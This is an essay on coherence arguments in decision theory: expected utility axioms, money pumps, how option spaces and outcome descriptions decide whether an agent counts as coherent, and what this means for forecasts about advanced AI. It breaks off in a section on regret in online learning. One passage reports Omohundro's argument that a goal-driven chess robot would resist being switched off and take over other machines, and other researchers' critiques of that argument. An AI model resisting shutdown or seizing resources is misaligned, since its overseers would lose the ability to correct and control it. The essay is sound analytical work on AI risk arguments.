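# Coherence relative to an option space, and what it means for AI risk arguments

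## Coherence arguments and how they are used to predict advanced AI

Coherence arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices relate to its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The arguments start with an agent whose preferences conflict with one another. Such an agent can make a series of payments and get nothing in return. Proponents conclude that an agent which never loses out in this way must choose as if it had given every possible outcome a number and always took the action with the highest average number. Economists and philosophers developed these arguments in the twentieth century as an account of rational choice. Since about 2007, some AI researchers have also used them to predict how advanced AI will behave. If conflicting preferences lead to losses, and a very capable AI will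 not accept those losses, then people can predict something about its behavior before anyone has built it.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An agent prefers one option to another when it ranks the first as more desirable, or more worth choosing, and is indifferent between them when it ranks them equally. *Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) notes that economists often equate preference with the choices an agent makes or would make, while most philosophers treat it as a judgement that explains those choices. Someone who only wants to forecast what a machine will do can mostly use the economists' definition.

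*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, so two evenings that differ only in the price of the taxi home are different outcomes for anyone who cares about money. Agents seldom know for certain which outcome an action will bring, so they usually choose from a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella is a lottery between a dry walk and a wet one.

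Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent. A ranking cannot supply this measure, because it gives the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them. Steele and Stefánsson show how lotteries can supply the distances. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We vary the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff represent the same preferences.

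The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each weighted by its probability. If a lottery L yields outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

For the traveller's lottery this comes to 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, or behaves as if it did. The "as if" matters for AI because a system can fit the definition without storing a utility function or computing any averages.

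### The four axioms

Why should anyone rank lotteries by their average utility, and not, say, by their worst outcome? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 by starting further back, with conditions on preference alone. There are four of them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
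- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of the same third lottery into both A and B does not change how the agent ranks them.

Each axiom has its critics, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. Continuity tends to seem the strangest at first. Many people would say they wouldn't accept any risk of death for $10, but Steele and Stefánsson observe that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

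The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and a set of lotteries over them that includes every mixture of its own members. An agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. An agent that breaks even one axiom is therefore not an expected utility maximiser over those lotteries.

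The theorem gives the conditions under which a certain description fits an agent. It doesn't determine what the agent should want, which could equally be money, chess victories or world peace. It also doesn't show that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off, which requires a further argument.

### What incoherence can cost

The best-known argument of this kind uses taxi rides. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It will pay $50 for a ride to a city it likes better. Starting in Berkeley, it pays $50 to reach San Francisco, another $50 to reach San Jose, and a third $50 to get back to Berkeley. It has spent $150 to end where it began, and it may make the same trip again.

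These preferences break transitivity, and no utility function fits them, because Berkeley would need a higher number than San Jose, San Jose a higher number than San Francisco, and San Francisco a higher number than Berkeley. The agent is still worse off by its own preferences, because it clearly prefers being in Berkeley to being in Berkeley with $150 less, and that comparison doesn't depend on how it ranks the cities.

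A sequence of offers like this is a money pump. The agent finds each offer acceptable, but accepting them all leaves it with less than it could have kept for free. Staying in Berkeley dominates the round trip, meaning it is better by the agent's own preferences however things turn out. Gustafsson adds that such a case counts against the preferences themselves only if the agent knows in advance what offers are coming, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader.

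The taxi example involves no uncertainty. Arbital also gives an argument for independence, which does involve uncertainty and is adapted from a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. Given a choice between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain $1 million. Given a choice between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, most people take the chance at $5 million. No single utility function over the sums of money explains both choices, because the second pair is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a tenth.

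Now suppose someone with these preferences holds the 10% ticket and pays a penny to swap it for the 9% ticket. Two ten-sided dice decide the draw, one for each digit of a number from 00 to 99, and both tickets lose unless the first die shows a 9. If it does, the 10% ticket now guarantees a million and the 9% ticket has a 90% chance of winning five million. The holder pays another penny to swap back, and ends up with the original ticket and two cents poorer. If the first die shows anything else, both tickets are worthless and the holder is one cent poorer. Keeping the original ticket would have been better in either case. The trap depends on the holder taking each offer as it comes, because someone who foresaw the second swap could refuse the first.

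Inconsistent choices can also waste resources when there is no trader to exploit them. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2017) describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about the number of lives saved. The options include a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million and a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved more people with the same money. Yudkowsky concludes that an administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows must act as if a life had one consistent price in dollars, at least when each purchase is small relative to the budget.

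How precisely the choices fix that price depends on the list. Suppose nothing on the list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life saved, and the administrator buys everything below that range and nothing above it. Then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 explain the choices equally well, and the administrator need not have any figure in mind.

### The prediction about advanced AI

The argument about AI puts these pieces together in three steps:

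1. Unless an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser, it is liable to pursue strategies that some other available strategy dominates. Coherence theorems are meant to establish this.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as an expected utility maximiser.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument at a conference in San Francisco (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). He conceded that an AI with a complicated history has no particular reason to obey a list of axioms, and thought it a much stronger argument to show that an AI loses something by disobeying them. So he recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", which he defined as anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His example was a driver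 circling between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, and the taxi story is based on it. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent of economics. Yudkowsky's essay makes the same case with pizza toppings and fruit, though he grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would consider "all possible vulnerabilities" and remove them in advance. People and animals still have vulnerabilities because evolution shaped them for the situations their ancestors met. He gives the example of a male bird, whose ancestors had never encountered a car bumper. When Omohundro was younger, the bird mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Markets also leave vulnerabilities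 in place, because competitors punish only the mistakes that somebody is currently exploiting.

This is a reason to expect some pressure towards coherence, but it doesn't show how coherent an AI would become. Omohundro added the condition that the repairs must not take too many resources. That condition could matter a great deal, because the great majority of the vulnerabilities an agent could have will never cause it any loss. Others base the second step on training and engineering instead, which would remove wasteful behaviour whether or not the AI examines itself.

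The conclusion in step 3 becomes alarming only with a further step, from maximising expected utility to pursuing goals in the world and gathering the means to achieve them. Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Having more of these helps with almost any goal. He therefore expected nearly every such system to tend to use resources efficiently, preserve itself, acquire more resources, and find new ways of raising its utility. He returned to these tendencies in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), where he opens the abstract by rejecting the idea that harmless goals make for a harmless AI.

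His standard illustration is a robot built to play chess, whose utility is the number of games it wins. It can't win any more games once it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to take over other machines, because more computing power would let it play more and better chess. Self-defence and theft both follow from the goal, even though nobody put them into the design, provided that the robot can think of such actions and carry them out.

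The theorems do not prove this much. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace repeats a point she credits to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. For example, a machine that lies twitching on the floor all day maximises a utility function that ranks those exact twitches highest. If every behaviour maximises some utility function, then learning that an AI will be a maximiser does not show that it will seek resources or anything else.

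Grace still thinks that growing coherence would tend to make an AI more goal-directed. An agent that makes its preferences consistent will probably end up with preferences close to the ones it started with. For example, a creature that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. A less conflicted agent also wastes less effort. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities spends much of its energy undoing its own work, and would get further under any one of them. This argument is plausible for systems that people build to get things done, but it assumes, without support from the theorems, that the AI already cares about ordinary things, such as money or points, that more resources would help it obtain.

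### Available from which set?

The first step of the argument refers to "some other available strategy". In the taxi story, the other strategy was to stay in Berkeley, and for the hospital administrator it was a different selection from the same list. Whether the agent counts as wasteful depends on which alternatives the person telling the story chooses to include. The option space is the set of actions, plans or policies against which someone judges an agent's choices.

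A household thermostat shows how much coherence can depend on the option space. Suppose the thermostat can only switch a boiler on or off, and we judge it by a utility function that puts a room temperature near 20 degrees first and a small fuel bill second. It turns the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer. Over these two actions, nobody can find a better choice than the one it makes, or a series of offers that would lead it to waste fuel.

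Suppose somebody leaves a window open in January, and the boiler runs all night to keep the room at 20 degrees. The thermostat still chooses faultlessly between "on" and "off". But if we add closing the window to the option space, that night's heating becomes wasteful, because the room could have been just as warm on much less fuel. Neither the thermostat nor the utility function has changed. Similarly, but on a far larger scale, an AI could show no exploitable inconsistency in the trades people actually offer it and still fall well short of the best plan it could carry out.

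## The different sets of options a claim of coherence can refer to

Even the thermostat could be judged against two sets of options, with and without the window. A more capable system has at least six, and people who call it coherent or incoherent seldom specify which one they mean. A chess program has all six. Suppose the program runs on a laptop, has ten seconds per move, and reaches a position with 34 legal moves. It plays a knight move that wins a pawn. It could have forced checkmate in fifteen moves by sacrificing its queen, but it didn't look that far ahead.

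### Six sets for one chess program

One set contains everything the program could physically bring about by running on that laptop. This includes the 34 moves, but also some things that have nothing to do with the rules of chess. For example, the program could search so widely that it fills the laptop's memory and the operating system closes other programs to make room.

A second set contains the options the program can represent. Its internal description of the world consists of boards, pieces and legal moves, so it can represent the queen sacrifice and every line of play that follows. It can't represent closing other programs, even though the memory this frees might help it win.

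The third set is the options the program's search finds with an acceptable amount of computation. If every position had 34 legal moves, there would be about 1.3 million ways to play the next two moves on each side, and more than 10⁴⁴ ways to play out the fifteen moves to checkmate. The program examined a tiny share of these lines, and the knight move was the best among those it examined.

A fourth set is the options that others offer an agent. In a chess game, the opponent strongly influences which choices come up, for instance by proposing an exchange of pieces or a draw. If the program values rooks far too highly, the mistake does no harm against opponents who never offer to trade a rook for anything. Money pumps involve this set because they need a trader to make the offers.

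The fifth set is the options an observer can name. A club player watching the program might consider four or five moves and find none better than the knight move. In that case, the program is efficient relative to that player. A stronger program observing the same game would identify the queen sacrifice as better. The two observers would differ on whether the program made a mistake, even though the rules and the aim of the game are the same for both.

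The last set contains the hypothetical choices that a theorem covers. A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires preferences over every lottery among the three. If a win has a utility of 1 and a loss 0, only the utility of a draw remains to be set. Suppose a chess program prefers a guaranteed draw to a 45% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing. Then the utility of a draw must be above 0.45. If the program also prefers a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing to a guaranteed draw, the utility of a draw must be below 0.40. No number meets both conditions, so the program is incoherent over these lotteries. It may never lose a game because of this, since nobody offers a chess program lotteries with stated odds.

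These sets overlap, but they are not nested. An observer can name moves that the program will never find, and the program can represent moves it cannot make, for example when the cable to an electronic board has come loose. Because the sets differ, the same knight move is faultless when compared with the lines the program examined, but throws away a certain win when compared with the moves it could represent.

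### Is it irrational to overlook an option?

Decision theorists usually start from a list of options and ask how to rank them. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) asks where the list comes from. The list cannot come from expected utility theory, because one can calculate the expected utility of any proposition. For example, the proposition that somebody discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but nobody can now make it true.

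Hedden rejects three accounts of an agent's options: what she is able to do, what she believes she can do, and what she knows she can do. The first is the obvious one, but it gives the wrong result for Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and that would be the best thing to do, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be strange to call her irrational for turning back. The second account fails because she might believe she could ford a creek that would sweep her away, and no one ought to do the impossible. On the third, Jane could have an option that a twin with the same beliefs and desires lacks. If the twin is at a creek that looks the same but is too strong to cross, and both are confident they can cross, only Jane is right. Only she then has the option of fording, though neither could tell which of them she was.

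Hedden's solution is that a person's options are the decisions they can make at that moment. Jane can decide to try to ford the creek, and the expected utility of that decision accounts for the chance that she will be swept downstream.

Whether this makes the queen sacrifice an option for the chess program depends on what it takes to be able to make a decision, which Hedden leaves open. On one view he discusses, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, you can decide on anything unless you believe you would fail to carry it out. Someone who has never thought of a plan has no such belief about it, so taken literally this view counts the plan as an option. On a stricter view, you must also believe that the decision would succeed, so a plan you've never thought of is not an option. The stricter view seems closer to how people choose. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, in *The Predicament of Choice*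 (2017), assumes that nobody can choose an option without having thought of it.

Hedden's account also addresses how finely to divide the options. A professor is invited to write an article. Accepting and writing it would be best, declining second best, and accepting without writing it worst. The professor expects to procrastinate and never write it. Declining is better if the options are "accept" and "decline", but accepting and writing is best if they are "accept and write", "accept and don't write" and "decline". The advice is therefore reversed by listing the options differently, although the professor's abilities are the same. On Hedden's account the professor should decide to decline, because they expect that deciding to accept and write would not lead to an article.

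If options are decisions made at a moment, then the taxi passenger in the money pump never had the option of taking or refusing a whole round trip, only separate decisions in Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. Hedden concludes that a losing series of choices doesn't show that the person who made it was irrational. The passenger may not have been irrational, then, but still lost $150. Anyone who wants to predict whether an AI will keep making such trips, or whether its owner will put up with them, needs to consider the series as well as the single decisions.

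Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, doubts that decisions solve the problem, because which decisions someone can make also depends on facts that person doesn't know. In a standard philosophical example, a demon is watching your brain and will strike you down if you are about to make a certain decision. Schwarz also describes a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind, picking one of thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. He has voluntary control over these combinations but couldn't describe or list them. So an agent can have many more options than it could consciously consider. A neural network that picks a chess move in a single pass, without searching through alternatives, is in much the same position as the marksman.

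Overlooking an option is a common case of what Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call limited awareness. They count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can therefore be unaware of a possibility because of a momentary lapse or because it lacks the concept. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. Those who chose hydropower did not know that burning coal changes the climate, which is one of the best reasons for their choice. They were also unaware of some options that people have today, such as generating large amounts of power from wind and sunlight.

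It would be harsh to call these people irrational for not building a solar farm. But Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often tell when they are likely to be missing something, without knowing what it is, and that this can reasonably change what they do. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, models someone who knows they are unaware of some options. Such a person is unwilling to commit to future choices, even when the contract can specify a different choice for each way that events might turn out. Ordinary uncertainty can't explain this, because someone who knew every option and every event would lose nothing by signing such a contract. Someone who suspects they'll think of a better option next month, however, could lose a great deal. An observer who assumed that the agent knew all its options might therefore mistake a sensible precaution for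 an inconsistency.

The remaining place to look for a fault is the search itself. Wedgwood argues that a limited agent can be irrational by choosing too quickly, before considering enough options, and also by continuing to look when it has already thought of enough. David Schmidtz gives a rule for when to stop in *Rationality Within Reason* (1992). Someone who is optimising, and who counts the cost of searching, stops when

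P(finding a better option) · U(finding a better option) − C(further search) < 0.

Suppose another ten seconds would give the chess program a 5% chance of finding a move that adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning. On average, that would add one point. If having ten seconds less later would lower that chance by two points, the program should play the knight move now. Schmidtz contrasts this with satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for stopping at the first option that is good enough. A satisficer may stop at the same moment, but it needs a standard for what counts as good enough, while an optimiser needs an estimate of how likely it is to find something better.

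The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* divides responses to limits like these into two groups. Some theorists, including Simon, change the standard so that a limited agent can meet it. Others, such as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, keep the standard and record how people fall short. The first approach seems right for judging how the chess program chose its move. If it stopped searching at a sensible point, missing the sacrifice was not irrational. But the sacrifice was still available, and a stronger player in the same position would have found it. A forecast about AI may depend on how much a choice gave up, which is a separate question from whether the choice was rational.

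### The last apple in the bowl

Whether choices count as coherent depends as much on how the outcomes are described as on which options are included. The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who sees one apple left in a bowl. The guest would like it but takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one.

The guest prefers nothing to an apple when one apple is on offer, but prefers an apple to nothing when there are two. No utility function over "apple" and "nothing" explains both choices. Sen called such preferences menu-dependent, because the ranking of two options depends on what else is on the menu. The guest isn't confused, though, and most people would do the same. Sen used such cases to argue that no one can find an inconsistency in a person's choices without knowing what the person was trying to do.

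The philosopher John Broome answers cases like this by describing the outcomes more fully, so that taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking an apple and leaving one behind. The guest ranks "an apple, with one left over" first, "nothing" second and "the last apple" third. A single utility function then fits both choices. An outcome is supposed to describe what the guest cares about, and these descriptions seem to do that correctly.

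The problem with this reply is that anyone can use it at any time. Suppose a second guest takes the apple on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, with the same bowl and the same company, and for no reason. We could describe the outcomes as "an apple on a Monday" and "an apple on a Tuesday", and the inconsistency would disappear. If every description includes the day, the menu and everything that came before, no outcome comes up twice and no two choices can conflict. In practice, people describe outcomes in much less detail, and the statistician Leonard Savage built his theory around simplified "small worlds" that leave most details out.

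Broome addressed this danger by counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Manners give someone a good reason to care whether an apple is the last one, but there is usually no good reason to care which day of the week it is taken. This limit works well for dinner guests, because people broadly agree on what is worth caring about. But it depends on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, which none of the four axioms supplies. That judgement is much harder to make for an AI with unfamiliar goals.

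### Every policy maximises something

Shah's point that every behaviour maximises some utility function is this problem applied to AI. Such a function exists for any policy, meaning a rule that fixes what a machine will do after every possible sequence of events. The function assigns a utility of 1 to each complete history of the world in which the machine always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to all other histories. A machine that follows the policy gets a utility of 1 whatever happens around it, so no other policy can do better. A chess program that gives away its queen on every twelfth move therefore maximises a utility function, and so does the taxi passenger, who counts as preferring to go round in circles.

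In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined whether the prediction of coherence still meant anything. He pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about hypothetical preferences at a single moment, while the prediction about AI is about a system's observed behaviour over time. Applying the theorem to that behaviour requires choosing what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are whole histories, Shah's objection applies, so Ngo also tried snapshots, where an outcome is the state of the whole world at one instant. The passenger who pays to travel in a circle is then incoherent, as the original story was meant to show.

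Snapshots, however, leave out some things people care about. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single snapshot contains enough information to determine whether you succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Many people also care about keeping promises or not lying, which also depend on past events. No theorem requires an agent to care only about snapshots, and Ngo thought histories were a better model of what humans care about.

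Snapshots can also rule out too little. A passenger who gets back to Berkeley is a little older, has new memories and may be sunburned, so the world never returns to exactly the same state. Any apparent inconsistency could be a preference about one of these details. We normally ignore such details, but doing so depends on a human sense of which ones matter. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, a bystander will think you're inconsistent, not that you value ice cream more when you remember having refused it. Ngo concluded that the claim about AI could be made meaningful only by sorting outcomes according to features that people find important, with an exception for goals that extend over time. The usual theorems would then no longer establish the claim. He proposed predicting behaviour using the looser idea of goal-directedness instead of formal coherence.

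Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by his general argument. His doubts barely weaken the point about whole histories, since that construction works whether or not the snapshot definition is useful. His proposal to give up on formal coherence is less well supported, because it assumes that no description between a snapshot and a complete history would work better.

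The construction can account for everything a machine does, but not for everything it might prefer. Suppose we could ask the machine to rank arbitrary lotteries over complete histories, including histories it could never bring about. Its answers could easily violate independence or transitivity, and redescribing the outcomes would not remove the violations, because the outcomes are already as detailed as they can be. So the claim of coherence is empty when outcomes are very fine and the options are limited to what the machine actually does. If we widen the options to the theorem's hypothetical lotteries, the claim has content again, but it is then about choices that nobody will ever observe.

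### Coarser outcomes

The usual reply to Shah is that realistic preferences are about coarser things than whole histories. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* tests this in a small model where an agent can move from any state to any other at every step, and only the final state has value. Suppose the states are rooms and the agent's policy is always to stay put. If this policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because an agent that starts in the kitchen stays there when it could go to the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because an agent that starts in the hall stays there too. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so the policy is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good, in which case any other policy would be just as good. With coarse outcomes, some behaviour therefore maximises no utility function except one that values every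 outcome equally.

The result depends on the assumption that only the final state matters. *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes the same point about the taxi passenger. The offers exploit someone who cares about which city they are in, but perhaps not someone who cares about the route between cities. To exploit an agent, a trader has to make offers in terms of what that agent values.

The way people build AI gives a better reason to expect it to have coarse preferences. Developers score a system on things they care about, such as whether the code runs or the package arrives. No developer cares about the random order in which a robot's motors twitch. Two histories that differ only in that order are scored as the same outcome, so no utility function over such outcomes can rank one order above another. This gives the claim about AI some content, but from facts about training rather than from the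 theorems.

A claim of coherence therefore needs two parameters, a set of menus and a rule that sorts complete histories into outcomes. An agent is coherent over those menus, relative to that rule, if some utility function on the outcomes and some set of probabilities give whatever the agent picks from a menu a higher expected utility than whatever it turns down, with ties only where the agent is indifferent. A finer rule can make this condition easier to satisfy but never harder, because any utility function on the coarse outcomes can be copied onto the finer ones.

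Suppose the taxi passenger's menus are the three rides and a plain choice between having $150 and not having it. The passenger's four choices over those menus are incoherent if an outcome is just a city and a sum of money, but coherent if an outcome also includes the route.

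## How coherence and efficiency change when options are added

If we fix the rule for sorting histories into outcomes, we can add options one at a time and see what happens to an agent that looked coherent before. People use "incoherent" for several different failings, and it helps to distinguish them. The blog post *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) describes one kind of coherence as having no shortfall from perfectly efficient agency. The shortfalls it lists include exploitability, missed opportunities and wasted resources.

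### Exploitable, dominated and inefficient

An agent is exploitable if some sequence of offers from a stated set would bring it a sure loss. A choice is dominated if another available option is better however things turn out, as with the taxi passenger's round trip. A choice is inefficient if some option in a stated set scores higher on the agent's own utility function.

A stallholder can fill her cart with either ice cream or umbrellas. Ice cream earns $100 on a sunny day and $20 on a rainy one, while umbrellas earn $10 on a sunny day and $90 on a rainy one. She cares only about the money and thinks the chance of sun is 80%, so she expects $84 from ice cream and $26 from umbrellas. If she loads the umbrellas, her choice is inefficient. Ice cream doesn't dominate umbrellas, though, because umbrellas would earn $70 more on a rainy day.

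Suppose the vendor loads the ice cream and takes it to her usual corner, although the council has just opened a pitch by the station for the same fee. She would earn $30 more there in any weather, so the station pitch dominates the corner. Suppose also that the only offers she gets come from a wholesaler who charges a fee to swap one cartload for another. She still isn't exploitable relative to those offers, because she never pays more for a swap than it adds to her expected takings, so no series of swaps can leave her with the cartload she started with and less money.

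She would be exploitable if her preferences among three cartloads were circular, like the taxi passenger's preferences among cities. She could then pay the wholesaler three fees and leave with the ice cream she arrived with.

An agent that is exploited through offers it could have refused has made a dominated choice, because refusing them would certainly have left it better off. If the agent has a utility function, a dominated choice is also inefficient, because an option that is better in every case is better on average. But a dominated choice doesn't always involve exploitation, and an inefficient choice isn't always dominated, so an agent may be very inefficient even if nobody can exploit it.

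### Contraction consistency

Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function and fixed probabilities, and x is a best option in a set S. If we remove options other than x from S to make a smaller set T, then x is also a best option in T. If some option in T had a higher expected utility than x, that option would also be in S, so x would not have been a best option in S.

An option that is best in a large set is also best in any smaller set that contains it, just as the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in their class. Economists call this property contraction consistency, or property α, and associate it with Sen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives a version that mentions only choices, in which an agent that would pick an option from a large set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it.

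We can also read the result in the other direction, from the small set to the large one. Write U(x, S) for all the utility functions that make x a best option in S. Then

if T ⊆ S, then U(x, S) ⊆ U(x, T).

Adding options never creates a new explanation of a fixed choice. It can rule out some or all of the existing ones, just as the tallest pupil in a class can be of average height for the school.

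The proof assumes that adding an option doesn't change the outcomes and probabilities of the old ones. *Preferences* describes a visitor who would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. The visitor seems to have reversed the ranking of tea and home because the offer revealed something about the friend, which changed what staying for tea means. Like the last apple in the bowl, this case supports Sen's (1993) argument in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we need to look beyond the choices themselves.

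### Three plans and two goods

Suppose an agent must choose one of three plans. P1 yields 10 units of food and no fuel, P2 yields 6 units of each, and P3 yields no food and 10 units of fuel. We can write these yields as (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 10). The agent picks P2.

Suppose also that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the two goods, with weight w on food and 1 − w on fuel. P2 is then worth 6 whatever the weight. P1 is worth 10w, which is no more than 6 if w is at most 0.6. P3 is worth 10(1 − w), which is no more than 6 if w is at least 0.4. Any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore explains the choice.

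A new plan that yields (9, 4) is worth 4 + 5w, which is more than 6 for any weight above 0.4. If the agent still picks P2 when this plan is available, only a weight of exactly 0.4 can explain the choice, and at that weight P2, P3 and the new plan are all worth 6. If the agent would pay even a tiny amount to get P2 instead of the others, no weight can explain the choice. Another kind of utility function still could, for example one in which extra units of a good quickly matter less once the agent has a few.

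Adding an option sometimes changes nothing. For example, the plan (8, 3) is halfway between P1 and P2, and it is worth more than 6 only for weights above 0.6, which P1 had already ruled out.

If we instead add (7, 6) to the original three plans, the new plan dominates P2 because it yields the same amount of fuel and more food. No weight can then explain choosing P2, and neither can any other utility function that always rises with the amount of each good.

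The last case adds (20, 20) to the original three plans. This plan is worth 20 at any weight, so an agent that stays with P2 gets 30% of the value it could have had, if we count having neither good as zero. But a trader who can offer only P1, P2 and P3 still can't exploit the agent. At a weight of 0.5, for example, the agent values the three plans at 5, 6 and 5. It accepts a swap only if the plan offered, minus the fee, is worth at least as much as what it already has. Its utility never falls, so it can't end up with the plan it started with and less money.

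| Plan added to P1, P2 and P3 | Weights on food that explain choosing P2 | P2's value as a share of the best plan's, at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% |
| (8, 3) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% |
| (9, 4) | 0.4 only | 92% |
| (7, 6) | None | 92% |
| (20, 20) | None | 30% |

At a weight of 0.5, (9, 4) and (7, 6) are both worth 6.5, so an agent that overlooks either one loses the same amount. Only (7, 6) dominates P2. Dominance lets an observer who doesn't know the agent's weights be sure that the agent fell short, but not by how much.

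The same arithmetic applies if the two numbers are payoffs in sun and rain and w is the probability of sun. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, show why it matters whether the agent can choose at random. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two dominates (4, 4), since each pays nothing in one kind of weather. But no probability of sun makes (4, 4) the best choice, because one of the other two always has an expected payoff of at least 5. Tossing a coin between those two has an expected payoff of 5 in either weather, so if the coin toss counts as an option, it dominates (4, 4). Cheng and Börgers prove that with a finite list of options, and under some technical conditions, any option that no such mixture strictly dominates is best for some belief. Without mixtures, an agent can pass a test for dominated choices even though no belief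 makes its choice the best one.

### Coherent within each menu, inconsistent across them

As with Shah's point about whole histories, some utility function will explain any single choice, but choices from different menus may not fit the same one. Suppose the agent picks P2 from all three plans but picks P1 when only P1 and P2 are on offer, and is not indifferent either time. The first choice requires a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second requires a weight above 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, and no utility function of any kind can explain both choices, because it would have to rank P2 both above and below P1.

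A trader who controls the menu might profit from this. While P3 is unavailable, the agent pays a small fee to swap P2 for P1. The trader then makes P3 available, and the agent pays again to return to P2. This works only if the agent considers each menu separately. The philosophy paper *Rational choice* proposes a standard for whole series of decisions. An agent fails it if its choices can lead to an outcome it would have rejected when choosing directly from all the outcomes the series could produce. This standard doesn't require contraction consistency, so a reversal between two menus is a reason to look for a losing series of offers but doesn't prove that one exists.

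Contraction consistency alone does not guarantee that one ranking can explain choices from every menu. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, cite Sen's result that a preference relation explains all of an agent's choices exactly when those choices satisfy contraction consistency and an expansion condition called γ. Under γ, an option the agent would pick from each of two menus is also one it would pick from the combined menu. The relation may still not be transitive, so guaranteeing a full ranking requires a stronger expansion condition, β. For example, if two restaurants tie for best among those within walking distance, and a friend's car then puts more restaurants within reach, β requires that the two either both stay among the best or both drop out.

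These conditions cover every possible menu of options. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and each extra option roughly doubles the number. Anyone testing an agent will see its choices from only a small share of these menus.

### Regret depends on the comparison class

Online learning is the study of programs that make a series of predictions and receive the right answer after each one. Researchers in this field state the set of alternatives as part of their measure of performance. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, defines a learner's regret relative to a set H of other predictors, which we can call the comparison class. If the learner loses one point for each mistake, then

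regret relative to H = learner's mistakes − mistakes of the best predictor in H.

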